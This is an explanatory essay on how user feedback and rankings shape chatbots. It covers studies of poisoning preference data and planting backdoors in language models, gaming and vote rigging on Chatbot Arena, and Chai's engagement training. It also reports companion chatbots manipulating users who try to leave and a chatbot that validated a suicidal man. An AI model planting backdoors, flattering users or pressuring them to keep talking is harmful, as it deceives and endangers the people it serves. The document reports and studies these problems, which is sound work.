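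The highest figures in *LLM Hypnosis* come from a separate test that no ordinary user could carry out. The researchers put false answers directly into the training data, paired with the plain question, without waiting for the model to produce them. Afterwards the model picked the falsehood in 97 per cent of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93 per cent of its answers to open-ended questions. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell only from 63.2 to 62.9 per cent.

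The researchers meant this as an upper limit on what training on preferences can do. It is evidence against the common view that such training changes only a model's tone and style. It also shows how much protection comes from letting the model write its own answers, because an ordinary user with the same number of poisoned examples had no effect on how the model answered open questions about the animal.

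### Do honest votes dilute the bad ones?

Poisoned examples can change a model even when clean ones far outnumber them. Hillel and colleagues varied the number of clean examples and found that with 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false financial news in 73 per cent of multiple-choice questions, compared with 34 per cent without poisoning. They suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in one direction, while the clean ones are mostly about other things and do little to counteract them. The experiment was much smaller than a system that collects millions of votes, so it only partly tests whether a few hundred bad votes would matter at that scale.

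If they are right, protection depends on how many honest people vote on the same question. A thousand honest votes on a fact about the stock market might protect it, while a million votes on recipes and cover letters would do little. Obscure subjects should then be easier targets than popular ones, though the experiment did not compare the two.

Earlier studies gave the attacker more power. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) imagined a dishonest paid rater who, like a voter, can change preferences but not the text. They reversed 5 per cent of the preferences in a dataset, choosing pairs in which the rejected answer was much longer than the preferred one. The trained model's answers became about a third longer, which costs customers more when they pay by length. Reversing the same number of preferences at random among the suitable pairs lengthened answers by only about a sixth.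 But this rater could choose from an entire dataset built from some 330,000 preferences, which no single chatbot user can do.

In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues let the attacker write the answers as well. The aim was to make a model mention a particular name, such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer, in a good or bad light. They added 3,500 poisoned comparisons (about 1 per cent) to a dataset of 349,000 drawn from Reddit votes, and 2,000 (about 5 per cent) to another of 44,000. Reward models trained on this data usually scored the poisoned answers above even the good answers in the original data. Three rounds of training on best-of-N selections then amplified this planted bias, as optimisation would any other flaw in a reward model, and 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. In ten of them, the model praised the chosen name in at least 95 per cent of its answers, often when the question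 had nothing to do with it.

*Best-of-Venom* also reports that an attacker who could influence only the reward model would probably fail unless the chatbot already mentioned the name in more than about 5 per cent of its answers. This result is directly relevant to voters and agrees with *LLM Hypnosis*, in which votes can only reinforce or discourage answers that the chatbot produces.

The best-known evidence against dilution comes from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text containing poisoned documents. These documents taught the models to produce gibberish only after a particular trigger phrase. Such triggered behaviour is called a backdoor. A hundred documents were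 too few, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, the poison was 0.00016 per cent of the text. The result was similar in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made very little difference to an attack with a given number of poisoned ones.

In Souly and colleagues' study, the attacker writes the poisoned text, which a voter cannot do. Clean text hardly ever contains the trigger phrase, so little of it contradicts what the poisoned text teaches. A false claim about a familiar subject would be harder to teach, because more of the clean text would contradict it.

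The number of poisoned examples needed also varies with the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs meant to make a small model secretly misuse its software tools. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, but the attack never worked with fewer than 750, even when they made up 49 per cent of the data.

Clean data can even help an attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and a model trained on them alone never answered in German. The researchers then trained a model on these lists plus 100,000 similar ones, written without the German instruction in reply to requests that did not mention Michael. This model answered in German 72 per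 cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it did not. The clean lists probably let the model learn what distinguished the poisoned ones. Unrelated clean data did not have this effect on its own, and the experiment did not involve votes, so it is only a reason to doubt that more clean data is always safer.

Some evidence suggests that dilution does offer protection. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which an attacker who adds false comparisons to a dataset may need a large number of them. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes PoisonBench, a benchmark in which the effect grew with the poisoned share of the data. This result does not contradict Souly and colleagues, because the number of poisoned examples rises with their share unless the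 size of the dataset also changes. For votes, dilution seems to offer weak protection on subjects that few other people vote on, and nobody appears to have shown how much it offers on other subjects.

### From the laboratory to a commercial chatbot

None of these studies documents an ordinary user changing a commercial chatbot in this way. Hillel and colleagues simulated the logs of a feedback system, trained models far smaller than the leading chatbots, and used 10,000 clean examples, far fewer than millions of votes. They acknowledge that companies may have safeguards that outsiders cannot test. Souly and colleagues did poison a commercial model, GPT-3.5-turbo, but through a service that lets customers fine-tune their own copy on data they upload.

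Real systems may also use votes less directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chatbot in production, reports that models trained to predict thumbs-up were too easy to exploit to serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. The team used them only as an extra score when ranking candidate answers, so a false vote would affect what the chatbot learned only if it changed the prediction enough to change the ranking. OpenAI had been less careful with the ChatGPT update it withdrew in April 2025, which included user votes in the reward.

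### Defences, and who can apply them

The designer can filter feedback before training. Baumgärtner and colleagues thought this would not work against their attack, because the poisoned answers closely resembled good ones. The answers in a voting attack are even harder to pick out, because the model wrote all of them. It is better to check the prompts, since an attacker has to send many unusual requests on one subject. A filter might detect that pattern, but *LLM Hypnosis* did not test one.

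Another approach is to limit the damage without trying to find the attacker. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, give each pair of answers a score for the harm that a false label could do:

s = β · ‖ψ(x, y₁) − ψ(x, y₂)‖

Here ψ is the list of numbers that represents an answer, and the bars measure the distance between two such lists. A false label would distort training more if the two answers were very different than if they were similar. The score is the same whichever answer the label favours, so an attacker cannot change it by reversing the label. A company that fears up to 1,000 false labels among 100,000 drops the 1,000 pairs with the highest scores, or gives them less weight.

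A proof shows that the method limits the remaining damage, but it covers only a simplified kind of model. It also assumes an attacker who reverses labels on existing pairs, whereas a chatbot user chooses the prompts as well. The company must guess how many labels are false, and it loses honest data along with the false. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for models that handle more than text, tries to estimate from the data how much to remove. It can also miss small sets of poisoned examples, or catch them only by discarding a lot of clean data.

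Filters that detect bad-faith feedback will also miss harmful feedback that is sincere. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* includes a real conversation in which someone got a chatbot to break its safety rules and then praised the answers.

Limiting votes per account is the platform's responsibility, since it can see who cast each vote. If the platform counted at most ten votes per account on a given subject, an attacker would need 20 accounts to supply the 200 poisoned examples in the standard experiment. Such a limit seems sensible and easy to apply, but none of these studies measured its effect. Its effectiveness would also depend on how well the platform detects fake accounts, which is a problem for public rankings too.

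The designer can also keep its data sources separate. Baumgärtner and colleagues had a clean reward model choose among answers from their poisoned chatbots. It picked few of the poisoned answers until these made up most of the candidates. The researchers did not then train a chatbot on its choices, so the test supports the idea but does not show how well it would work over several rounds. Further training on clean data may also help. Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened a backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison had entered the data.

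Audits before release have to test for poisoning specifically, because poisoned models can pass general tests. The poisoned models in *LLM Hypnosis* kept their scores for general ability, and the poisoned reward models in *Best-of-Venom* judged ordinary answers as accurately as clean reward models did. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026), poisoned models gave toxic answers at least 99.7 per cent of the time after a trigger phrase, but no more than 0.5 per cent of the time without it. That study looks for signs of poisoning in how training changed the model's parameters, and its method separated poisoned models from clean ones best when it had known backdoors for comparison. But the smallest poisoned share it tested was 1 per cent, far more than one user would contribute to a large pool of votes.

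A company can run such an audit on its own model at any time, while an outside body would need access and money. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) presents a scenario in which an authority checks a provider's model against its own collection of models, which in one version contains 90 poisoned models and 90 clean ones.

Insecure code is the easiest case to catch, because a simple program can search for it. Hillel and colleagues used such a program to score their results, and the company and the programmers who use its chatbot could run one too. False facts can't be found this way, but the company could compare the chatbot's answers before and after an update on any subject that had attracted an unusual burst of votes.

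As with Tay, the attackers' guilt would not excuse the company. Companies that train on votes can no longer call this attack unforeseeable, because Hillel and colleagues contacted the major providers about it.

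## Gaming the votes of Chatbot Arena

Votes can shape a chatbot without entering its training data, because companies compete for places in public rankings. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the best-known ranking, Chatbot Arena, in 2023. The site later changed its name to LMArena and then to Arena. Anyone who visits can vote, and the site ranks models by those votes. In April 2025 Meta advertised a Chatbot Arena score that came from a different version of its model than the one it released. The same month, researchers accused the site of favouring a few large companies.

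### From blind votes to scores

A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. The site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the reveal count towards the ranking. This stops a famous name from swaying the vote, but the style of an answer still can.

A simple count of wins would be unfair to a model that had mostly met strong opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method for paired comparisons from 1952. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the most detailed critique of the site, give its formula:

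P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Here πᵢ is the strength of model i, a positive number. The scores use a scale borrowed from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means ten times the strength. Suppose one model scores 1,300 and another 1,200. The first is 10^(100/400), or about 1.78, times as strong, so it should win 1.78 of every 2.78 votes, or 64 per cent. With a lead of 20 points, it should win about 53 per cent.

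A program calculates the scores that make the actual votes most probable. This is the same calculation that trains a reward model, except that it scores chatbots instead of individual answers. Since the program fits all the scores together, a vote between two models can also slightly change a third model's score.

### Why companies aim at the ranking

The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) observed in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that, by April 2025, people were judging billions of dollars of AI investment by Chatbot Arena scores. A high ranking is also good publicity. Developers usually end a project with several candidate models, each better at some tasks than the others, and Singh and colleagues note that a clear lead on the site can settle which one to release.

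The site also supplies training material. A company that runs its own model for the site sees every prompt users send to that model. An earlier version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* also offered companies a sample of up to 20 per cent of the votes on their unreleased models.

To measure how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of training data from the site. They used GPT-4o to judge each copy's answers against those of a small Meta model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site's users.

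| Share of training data from the site | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the site. Repeated prompts may contribute to these gains, since 7.3 per cent of the prompts they received from the site in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January.

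LMArena correctly objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard has no human voters, so the experiment cannot show a gain on the site itself. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6 per cent correlation between ArenaHard results and the site's rankings, but a correlation among existing models might not hold for one trained on the site's data. MMLU is also a poor test of whether the gain carries over to real use, because a model can get better at conversation without getting better at exam questions. The experiment shows that training on the site's data helps with prompts of the same kind, but not how much of the gain ordinary users would notice.

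### Picking the luckiest score

Chatbot Arena let companies test unreleased models under code names, see the results privately and decide which model to release. From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues sampled its battles and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They counted 10 from Google, none from academic laboratories, and 27 from Meta, all in the month before it released Llama 4. The counts are approximate because models sometimes name the wrong maker.

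Testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score is best-of-N selection among whole models. It selects partly for luck, so it can raise the published score even if no version is better than the others. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good versions, and each score has a standard error of 10 points, meaning that chance typically moves it about that far up or down. On average, the highest of the 27 scores will be about two standard errors above the true value, so if the company publishes only that score, its model will look about 20 points too good. The error would be about 6 points with two versions, 15 with ten, and 22 with fifty.

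Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale. Several of them worked for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the site, and they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped, so the test showed only statistical noise. This is true, but a company can exploit noise by publishing the higher of two scores. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, though some of that gap may have reflected a real difference in quality.

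The operators have a stronger case about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulates the gain but puts it at about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena pointed out that the result depends on how widely the simulated scores vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would fit a standard error of about 5 points if all 50 versions were equally good.

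LMArena also argued that the error disappears as new votes arrive. If a score that is 20 points too high is based on 2,000 votes, 2,000 more votes will cut the error to about 10 points, and 6,000 more will cut it to about 5. But companies announce their scores at launch, when the error is largest and journalists are paying most attention.

The operators also defended private testing by arguing that it helps companies find their best model. This is a real benefit, provided that the versions differ and the one Arena's voters like best is also the best for everyone else.

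### Who got the tests and the data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also accuses the site of favouritism. Singh and colleagues combined several sources covering 2 million battles and 243 models, and estimated that Google received 19.2 per cent of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7 per cent. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34 per cent of battles, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3 per cent. Private testing widens the gap because each extra version collects its own prompts.

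The researchers also found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the ranking when users' prompts change. The share of prompts in Russian, for example, rose from 1 per cent in April 2023 to 15.7 per cent in December 2024. A model that was good at Russian but stopped appearing in battles early would have had little chance to earn points for it.

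LMArena replied that open models made up 40.9 per cent of the site's battles, and that the paper implied a share of 8.8 per cent by leaving out models such as Llama. The published version of the paper counts such models separately from fully open-source ones, which have 8.9 per cent. Together the two groups have 38.6 per cent, close to LMArena's figure, so the dispute is mainly about whether the split is fair. LMArena said that it deliberately showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the largest companies often had several of them.

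The operators said that any company could submit as many versions for private testing as the site had room for. They had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. They also denied that the policy was secret. LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, had written in March 2024 that it worked with companies on "preview testing". But LMArena also promised in its reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that companies could test several versions, which suggests that the old one had not. The site had therefore disclosed that private testing took place, but readers could not tell how many versions a company had tested to get a published score.

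### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released two Llama 4 models in early April 2025. Its announcement, which Willison reproduced, credited one of them, Maverick, with "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put Maverick second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta said in small print that it had optimised the experimental version "for conversationality". The version developers could download was different.

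A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experimented with "all types of custom variants" (*Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks*, 2025). Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained on test questions, and blamed uneven quality on early technical problems. The Verge noted that Meta had not explicitly broken Chatbot Arena's rules.

LMArena promised stricter policies and said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the downloadable version to the site. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reported that this version was in 32nd place by 12 April, but warned that many models had nearly equal scores and that the list placed some older systems above widely used newer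 ones.

Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. According to The Decoder's report on the interview, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he also said he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama. His remark supports what the small print had already shown, but he did not witness how the decision was made.

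Meta deserves most of the blame for the misleading score. It knew the two versions differed, but it put the score in its headline claims and explained the difference only in small print. Chatbot Arena shares some responsibility, because it listed a model labelled "Experimental" in a ranking that people used to choose products. The voters did nothing wrong, since they honestly preferred the answers they saw.

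### Length, layout and charm

The published battles help explain why people voted for the experimental Maverick. The Decoder found that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Chatbot Arena has a setting called style control that corrects for some of these features. When The Decoder switched it on, Maverick dropped from second place to fifth.

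Style control adds the visible features of an answer to the Bradley-Terry calculation. In simplified form, with c as the number of points that extra length is worth, it looks like this:

effective lead = (scoreᵢ − scoreⱼ) + c · (lengthᵢ − lengthⱼ) + similar terms for formatting

The program estimates c and the scores together from the votes. If two models are equally good but the one that writes longer answers wins 57 per cent of the time, that model would appear to lead by about 50 points without the correction. With the correction, the program can attribute those points to length and give both models the same score. It can separate the effect of length from that of quality because each model's answers vary in length from prompt to prompt.

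Style control has two weaknesses. A longer answer sometimes wins because it contains more useful information, and style control then takes away points the model earned. It also corrects only for features that a program can measure, such as the number of words and headings, and flattery or false confidence could win votes without increasing either. The Maverick figures cannot show how much of the experimental version's appeal came from such qualities, because that version's fifth place was on the style-controlled list and the downloadable version's 32nd place was on the ordinary one.

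The site has kept finding influences of this kind. In August 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it stopped using style control by default in its ranking of search tools, because style affected those votes differently. In May 2026 it began counting votes from battles that start in the middle of an ordinary chat. It found that voters in these battles favoured both the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat, and it corrected for both.

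Voters can often tell when code or a translation is wrong, so *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper about AI, goes too far when it concludes that such rankings seem to measure how persuasive an answer is to typical users with typical questions. But like paid raters, voters seldom find out whether advice worked. They are also an unusual group. Singh and colleagues say that the site's users lean towards software developers, and cite a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

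### Rigged votes

A dishonest voter who can guess which model wrote an answer can also vote for a favourite every time. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) estimated how many votes it would take to raise a model's ranking this way. The researchers simulated the attacks on about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models, to avoid corrupting the real ranking.

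With more than 190 models on the site, each appears in only about 1 per cent of battles, so an attacker who votes only when the model they want to promote appears makes slow progress. Min and colleagues cite a parallel study by Huang and colleagues, in which moving a model up one place took more than 10,000 votes near the bottom of the ranking and more than 20,000 near the top. But a vote between two models can also change the rank of a third, so an attacker can use every battle. Min and colleagues found that a few hundred such votes could improve a model's rank. In one simulation, about 27,000 ordinary votes moved a small Microsoft model up one place, while rigged voting moved it up 15.

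The site already used software to detect bots, limited the number of votes from each internet address, looked for abnormal voting patterns and threw out votes where an answer had revealed the model's name. Min and colleagues thought that daily limits could stop an attack that needed 10,000 votes. An attack that needs hundreds is harder to stop this way, because the attacker can spread the votes over more days or addresses. The researchers warned the operators in September 2024, and after testing several further defences they concluded that the site needed stronger ones.

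In July 2025 Chatbot Arena improved its detection of prompts that try to make a model reveal its identity, which affected less than 4 per cent of votes. It also limited how often the same popular prompt could count, which removed about 10 per cent of votes. In September 2025 it began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous records.

Singh and colleagues did not study rigging, but they noticed a risk created by the site's operators, who told companies when testing of their models began and which code names the models had. Employees with that information could more easily recognise their own company's model and vote for it. Neither paper reports that anyone has done this.

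### What the keeper of a ranking owes

*The Leaderboard Illusion* ended with five demands. By October 2026 Arena had met some of them, judging by the rules in its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Demand in 2025 | Rules in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested | Companies still get private results and can withdraw a version |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Several allowed, with no fixed number |
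| Retire open and closed models at equal rates | Arena decides which models to retire, with no quotas |
| Show models to voters fairly | Public models normally have an equal chance, with some adjustments |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

The change in sampling is recent, since the rules of LMArena (2025) still gave models with higher scores a better chance of appearing in September 2025. Another new rule addresses the Maverick problem. A company may now have a model listed shortly before its public release only if it confirms in writing that the listed and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ. Arena also labels scores from private testing "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive.

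Over the same period the site became a large business. It raised $100 million in May 2025 and $150 million in January 2026, according to CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise*. Its latest round, in October 2026, raised $200 million, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*. The company has sold evaluations to AI developers and other businesses since September 2025, and its annualized revenue reached $100 million in June 2026. LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations to improve their models.

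Arena therefore earns money from companies that it ranks, although in a statement quoted in Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones* it presents itself as the neutral third party that the world needs. This income creates a conflict of interest, but it is not evidence that anyone has bought a better score. The accusations of 2025 do not show whether anyone has, because Singh and colleagues' data end about five months before the paid service began.

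The company now also uses measures other than votes. Its ranking of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, launched in June 2026 and is based partly on the agents' behaviour and on users' signs of disapproval. In October it added an index of failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. These measures need as much care as votes do. Arena admitted in September that its score for how well agents respond to correction had counted only the turns after a user corrected a mistake. An agent that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to pass, and one that made none earned no credit. Arena changed the formula and explained why, as users of a ranking should be able to expect.

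Arena has a stronger duty to readers where they cannot protect themselves. A developer choosing a model can read the small print and run a few tests, but cannot find out how many versions a company tried before publishing its best score. Arena knows that number and could print it beside the score. The number alone would reveal little about a company's plans, and a company that objected could choose not to test on the site.

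Arena could also keep the votes used to choose a version separate from the votes used to rank it. If the published score came only from votes cast after release, luck in private testing could not raise it. New models would then take some days or weeks to appear in the ranking. The "preliminary" label is a weaker remedy, because careful readers will notice it but companies can still advertise the early score. Arena can make the stricter calculation, as it showed in July 2026 when it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in four rankings using only votes from 1 July onwards.

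Outsiders cannot do this themselves. Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its data, but Singh and colleagues found that the datasets released by 2025 left out the private battles.

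## Chai's training for longer conversations

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Meta had tuned a model for a ranking that someone else designed, but Chai chose its own target and published the method. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) argue that a social chatbot should above all be engaging and entertaining, and describe how the company trained for that.

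### What Chai counted

Chai's main goal was retention, the share of new users who are active on the 30th day after their first conversation. Retention takes a month to measure, so the team also used mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends in a session, which is available within hours. A third measure, the retry rate, is the share of the chatbot's answers that users asked it to redo at least once.

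Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and come back more often. They therefore treated conversation length as a proxy for retention, and both as proxies for enjoyment.

On one day in October 2022, half of the app's conversations had ten messages or fewer, while 0.1 per cent had more than 5,000. A few very long conversations can greatly change an average, so the team left out every conversation of more than 100 messages. This made the statistic more stable, but it also removed the conversations most likely to show that somebody was using the app too much.

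### Rewarding answers that get a reply

Chai took its labels from users' behaviour, whereas OpenAI had paid contractors to rank answers for InstructGPT. An answer counted as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it. With K set to 1, any reply from the user was enough. With K set to 2, the first eight answers in a conversation of ten counted as engaging and the last two did not, regardless of their content.

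Someone who stops because dinner is ready therefore marks down the last answers just as a bored user does. Over millions of conversations, accidents like this should largely cancel out, since they have nothing to do with the answer. Goodbyes are different. A friendly goodbye is usually the last answer in a conversation, so the rule usually counts it as a failure. (Heart reactions, which Meta used, had the opposite bias and rewarded ending a conversation.)

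To build a reward model, the team trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model, on up to 24 million labelled answers. The reward model used the last part of a conversation to predict whether a proposed answer would count as engaging. The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which Chai had fine-tuned on novels because training on ordinary dialogue made it bland.

Chai used the reward model for best-of-N selection, with four candidate answers per turn. That is a KL distance of only about 0.6, so Chai optimised gently compared with Gao and colleagues' experiments. Sixteen candidates lengthened conversations by roughly another 14 per cent but required four times the computing. Users also dislike waiting, and conversations became 3 per cent shorter when the team added a one-second delay.

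### The A/B tests

Chai compared users who got the reward model with users who got the same chatbot without it. Irvine and colleagues report a headline increase in conversation length of up to 70 per cent. The highest figure in their detailed results is about 54 per cent, and part of that came from switching to a different version of GPT-J. With the original chatbot, a reward model trained on 12 million answers made conversations 51 per cent longer.

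To measure retention, the team followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for 30 days. In one test, they compared three reward models, each trained to predict something different, against a baseline with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user writes again | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another version | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
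| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 per cent of new users would have been active on day 30 without a reward model, the best one would have raised that to 13 per cent. Irvine and colleagues do not give the actual rate.

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points either way, so the difference between the first two rows is probably real. Irvine and colleagues write in their summary that longer conversations led to the 30 per cent gain in retention, but the table doesn't support such a simple link. Conversation length was a rather poor proxy for retention, which Chai could tell only because it measured both.

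### The metric worked as intended

Chai's researchers did not measure users' welfare or ask whether they felt less lonely, saw their friends less or regretted the time they had spent. The closest measure was a star rating, which the app requested for 5 per cent of answers, and 84 per cent of those ratings were the maximum four stars.

Chai's system raised its reward by keeping people talking, which was what the company wanted, and retention rose too. This was not reward hacking in the narrow sense, and nobody needed to trick the reward model or poison its data. The dispute is about whether Chai chose the right goal.

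There is a reasonable case for retention, since Chai sells entertainment and people tend to return to a game or a television series because they enjoy it. But people also return out of habit or loneliness, and those visits count toward retention too. Chai was unusually well placed to find out how much this mattered, because it already had randomly assigned groups of 10,000 people and could have asked both groups after a month how they were doing.

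The company's next paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), also aimed for user engagement. Lu, Liu and colleagues concede that retention "may not perfectly align with the metrics that are of true interest", so they also measure the average time that users spend on the app. Their method picks one of three small models at random to write each answer, and each model still uses the same kind of reward model as in 2023. In 30-day A/B tests, the mixture beat a much larger OpenAI model on both retention and time spent.

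### Long sessions or frequent ones

Data from another chatbot, Microsoft's Zo, suggest that a company may have to choose between longer sessions and more frequent ones. More than a million people talked to Zo between its launch in late 2016 and its closure in 2019. Brinkman and Grudin (2024), in *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, studied the complete chat logs of 2,000 of them. The 10% of users with the longest average sessions started fewer sessions than average, and the 10% with the most sessions had shorter sessions than average.

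Brinkman and Grudin ask whether designers should encourage long conversations if people then come back less. They acknowledge that their data are only correlational, and some of the pattern may be an artefact. A user who tried Zo once and talked for three hours has a very high average conversation length, which someone with 50 sessions is unlikely to match. Chai's experiment is better evidence because it assigned users at random. In that experiment, conversation length and retention both rose, but by very different amounts depending on what the company trained for.

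The pattern also did not hold for every kind of user. People who treated Zo as a girlfriend averaged 40 exchanges per session over 10 sessions, and those who wanted a friend averaged 23 exchanges per session over 12 sessions. People who came to test Zo, troll it or play its games averaged between three and five sessions, with about 8 to 21 exchanges in each. Many of the friendship seekers appeared to be young people who had been bullied or left out, although the researchers did not know users' ages. The most engaged users may therefore include some who are especially vulnerable.

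### A death in Belgium

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man in his thirties had killed himself after six weeks of intense conversation with a chatbot called Eliza on Chai's app (*Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza*, 2023). The man, whom the newspaper called Pierre, was a health researcher with two young children. He had become obsessed with climate change and cut off from his family.

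La Libre's reporters read the conversations, in which Eliza agreed with almost everything Pierre said, told him that his wife and children were dead, and claimed that he loved it more than he loved his wife. He suggested sacrificing himself if Eliza would save the planet. According to Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'*, the chatbot did not try to dissuade him when he shared suicidal thoughts. His widow is convinced that he would be alive without Eliza, and a psychiatrist he saw occasionally agreed. But Pierre's distress began well before he used the app. About a year earlier, his wife had urged him to go to an emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to admit or treat him.

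Chai responded by adding a notice that directs users to help when they mention suicide. Co-founder William Beauchamp said that staff had "worked around the clock" on it once they heard of the death. A reporter then tested the app for Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023) and found that it still gave dangerous information about suicide when asked.

Another co-founder, Thomas Rialan, told Vice that it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI, the group that made GPT-J, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work. His statement is strong evidence about who shaped the chatbot's manner, but it does not show that engagement training caused the death. None of these reports says which version of the model Pierre used, or whether a reward model was choosing its answers. Chatbots can also be sycophantic without any training for engagement, and a character's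 written description can make a chatbot act possessive. Still, a system rewarded for getting replies could plausibly favour declarations of love over advice to close the app and call a doctor. Researchers could test this by giving the chatbot the same conversations with and without the reward model and comparing the answers.

Chai's duty to prevent harm does not depend on the result. Beauchamp told Vice that an app with millions of users sees "the entire spectrum of human behavior". That was already true before Pierre died, and a company that designs chatbots for emotional attachment should expect some suicidal users. Chai should have included the crisis notice from the start. Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, said more broadly that using an algorithm does not free publishers from responsibility for what it produces.

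### Apps that argue with a goodbye

The clearest evidence that engagement can rise without enjoyment comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), which examines what companion apps do when users try to leave. The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of conversations, the share that included a farewell ranged from about 12 to 23 per cent, and it passed half among some of the longest conversations.

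The researchers then tested six apps, with 200 conversations on each. A language model, GPT-4o, played the user for four exchanges and then sent a goodbye, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. They counted it as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, or role-played physically stopping them. The rates of manipulative replies were 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai, an average of 37.4 per cent across these five apps. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none.

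To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Some got a polite farewell, and others got one of five manipulative replies modelled on the apps. People who got the polite farewell sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. Those who were told "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.6 and stayed for 98 seconds. The other four replies produced between 0.9 and 1.6 messages. The researchers' description of the largest effect as a 14-fold increase is accurate, but it makes 82 extra seconds sound dramatic.

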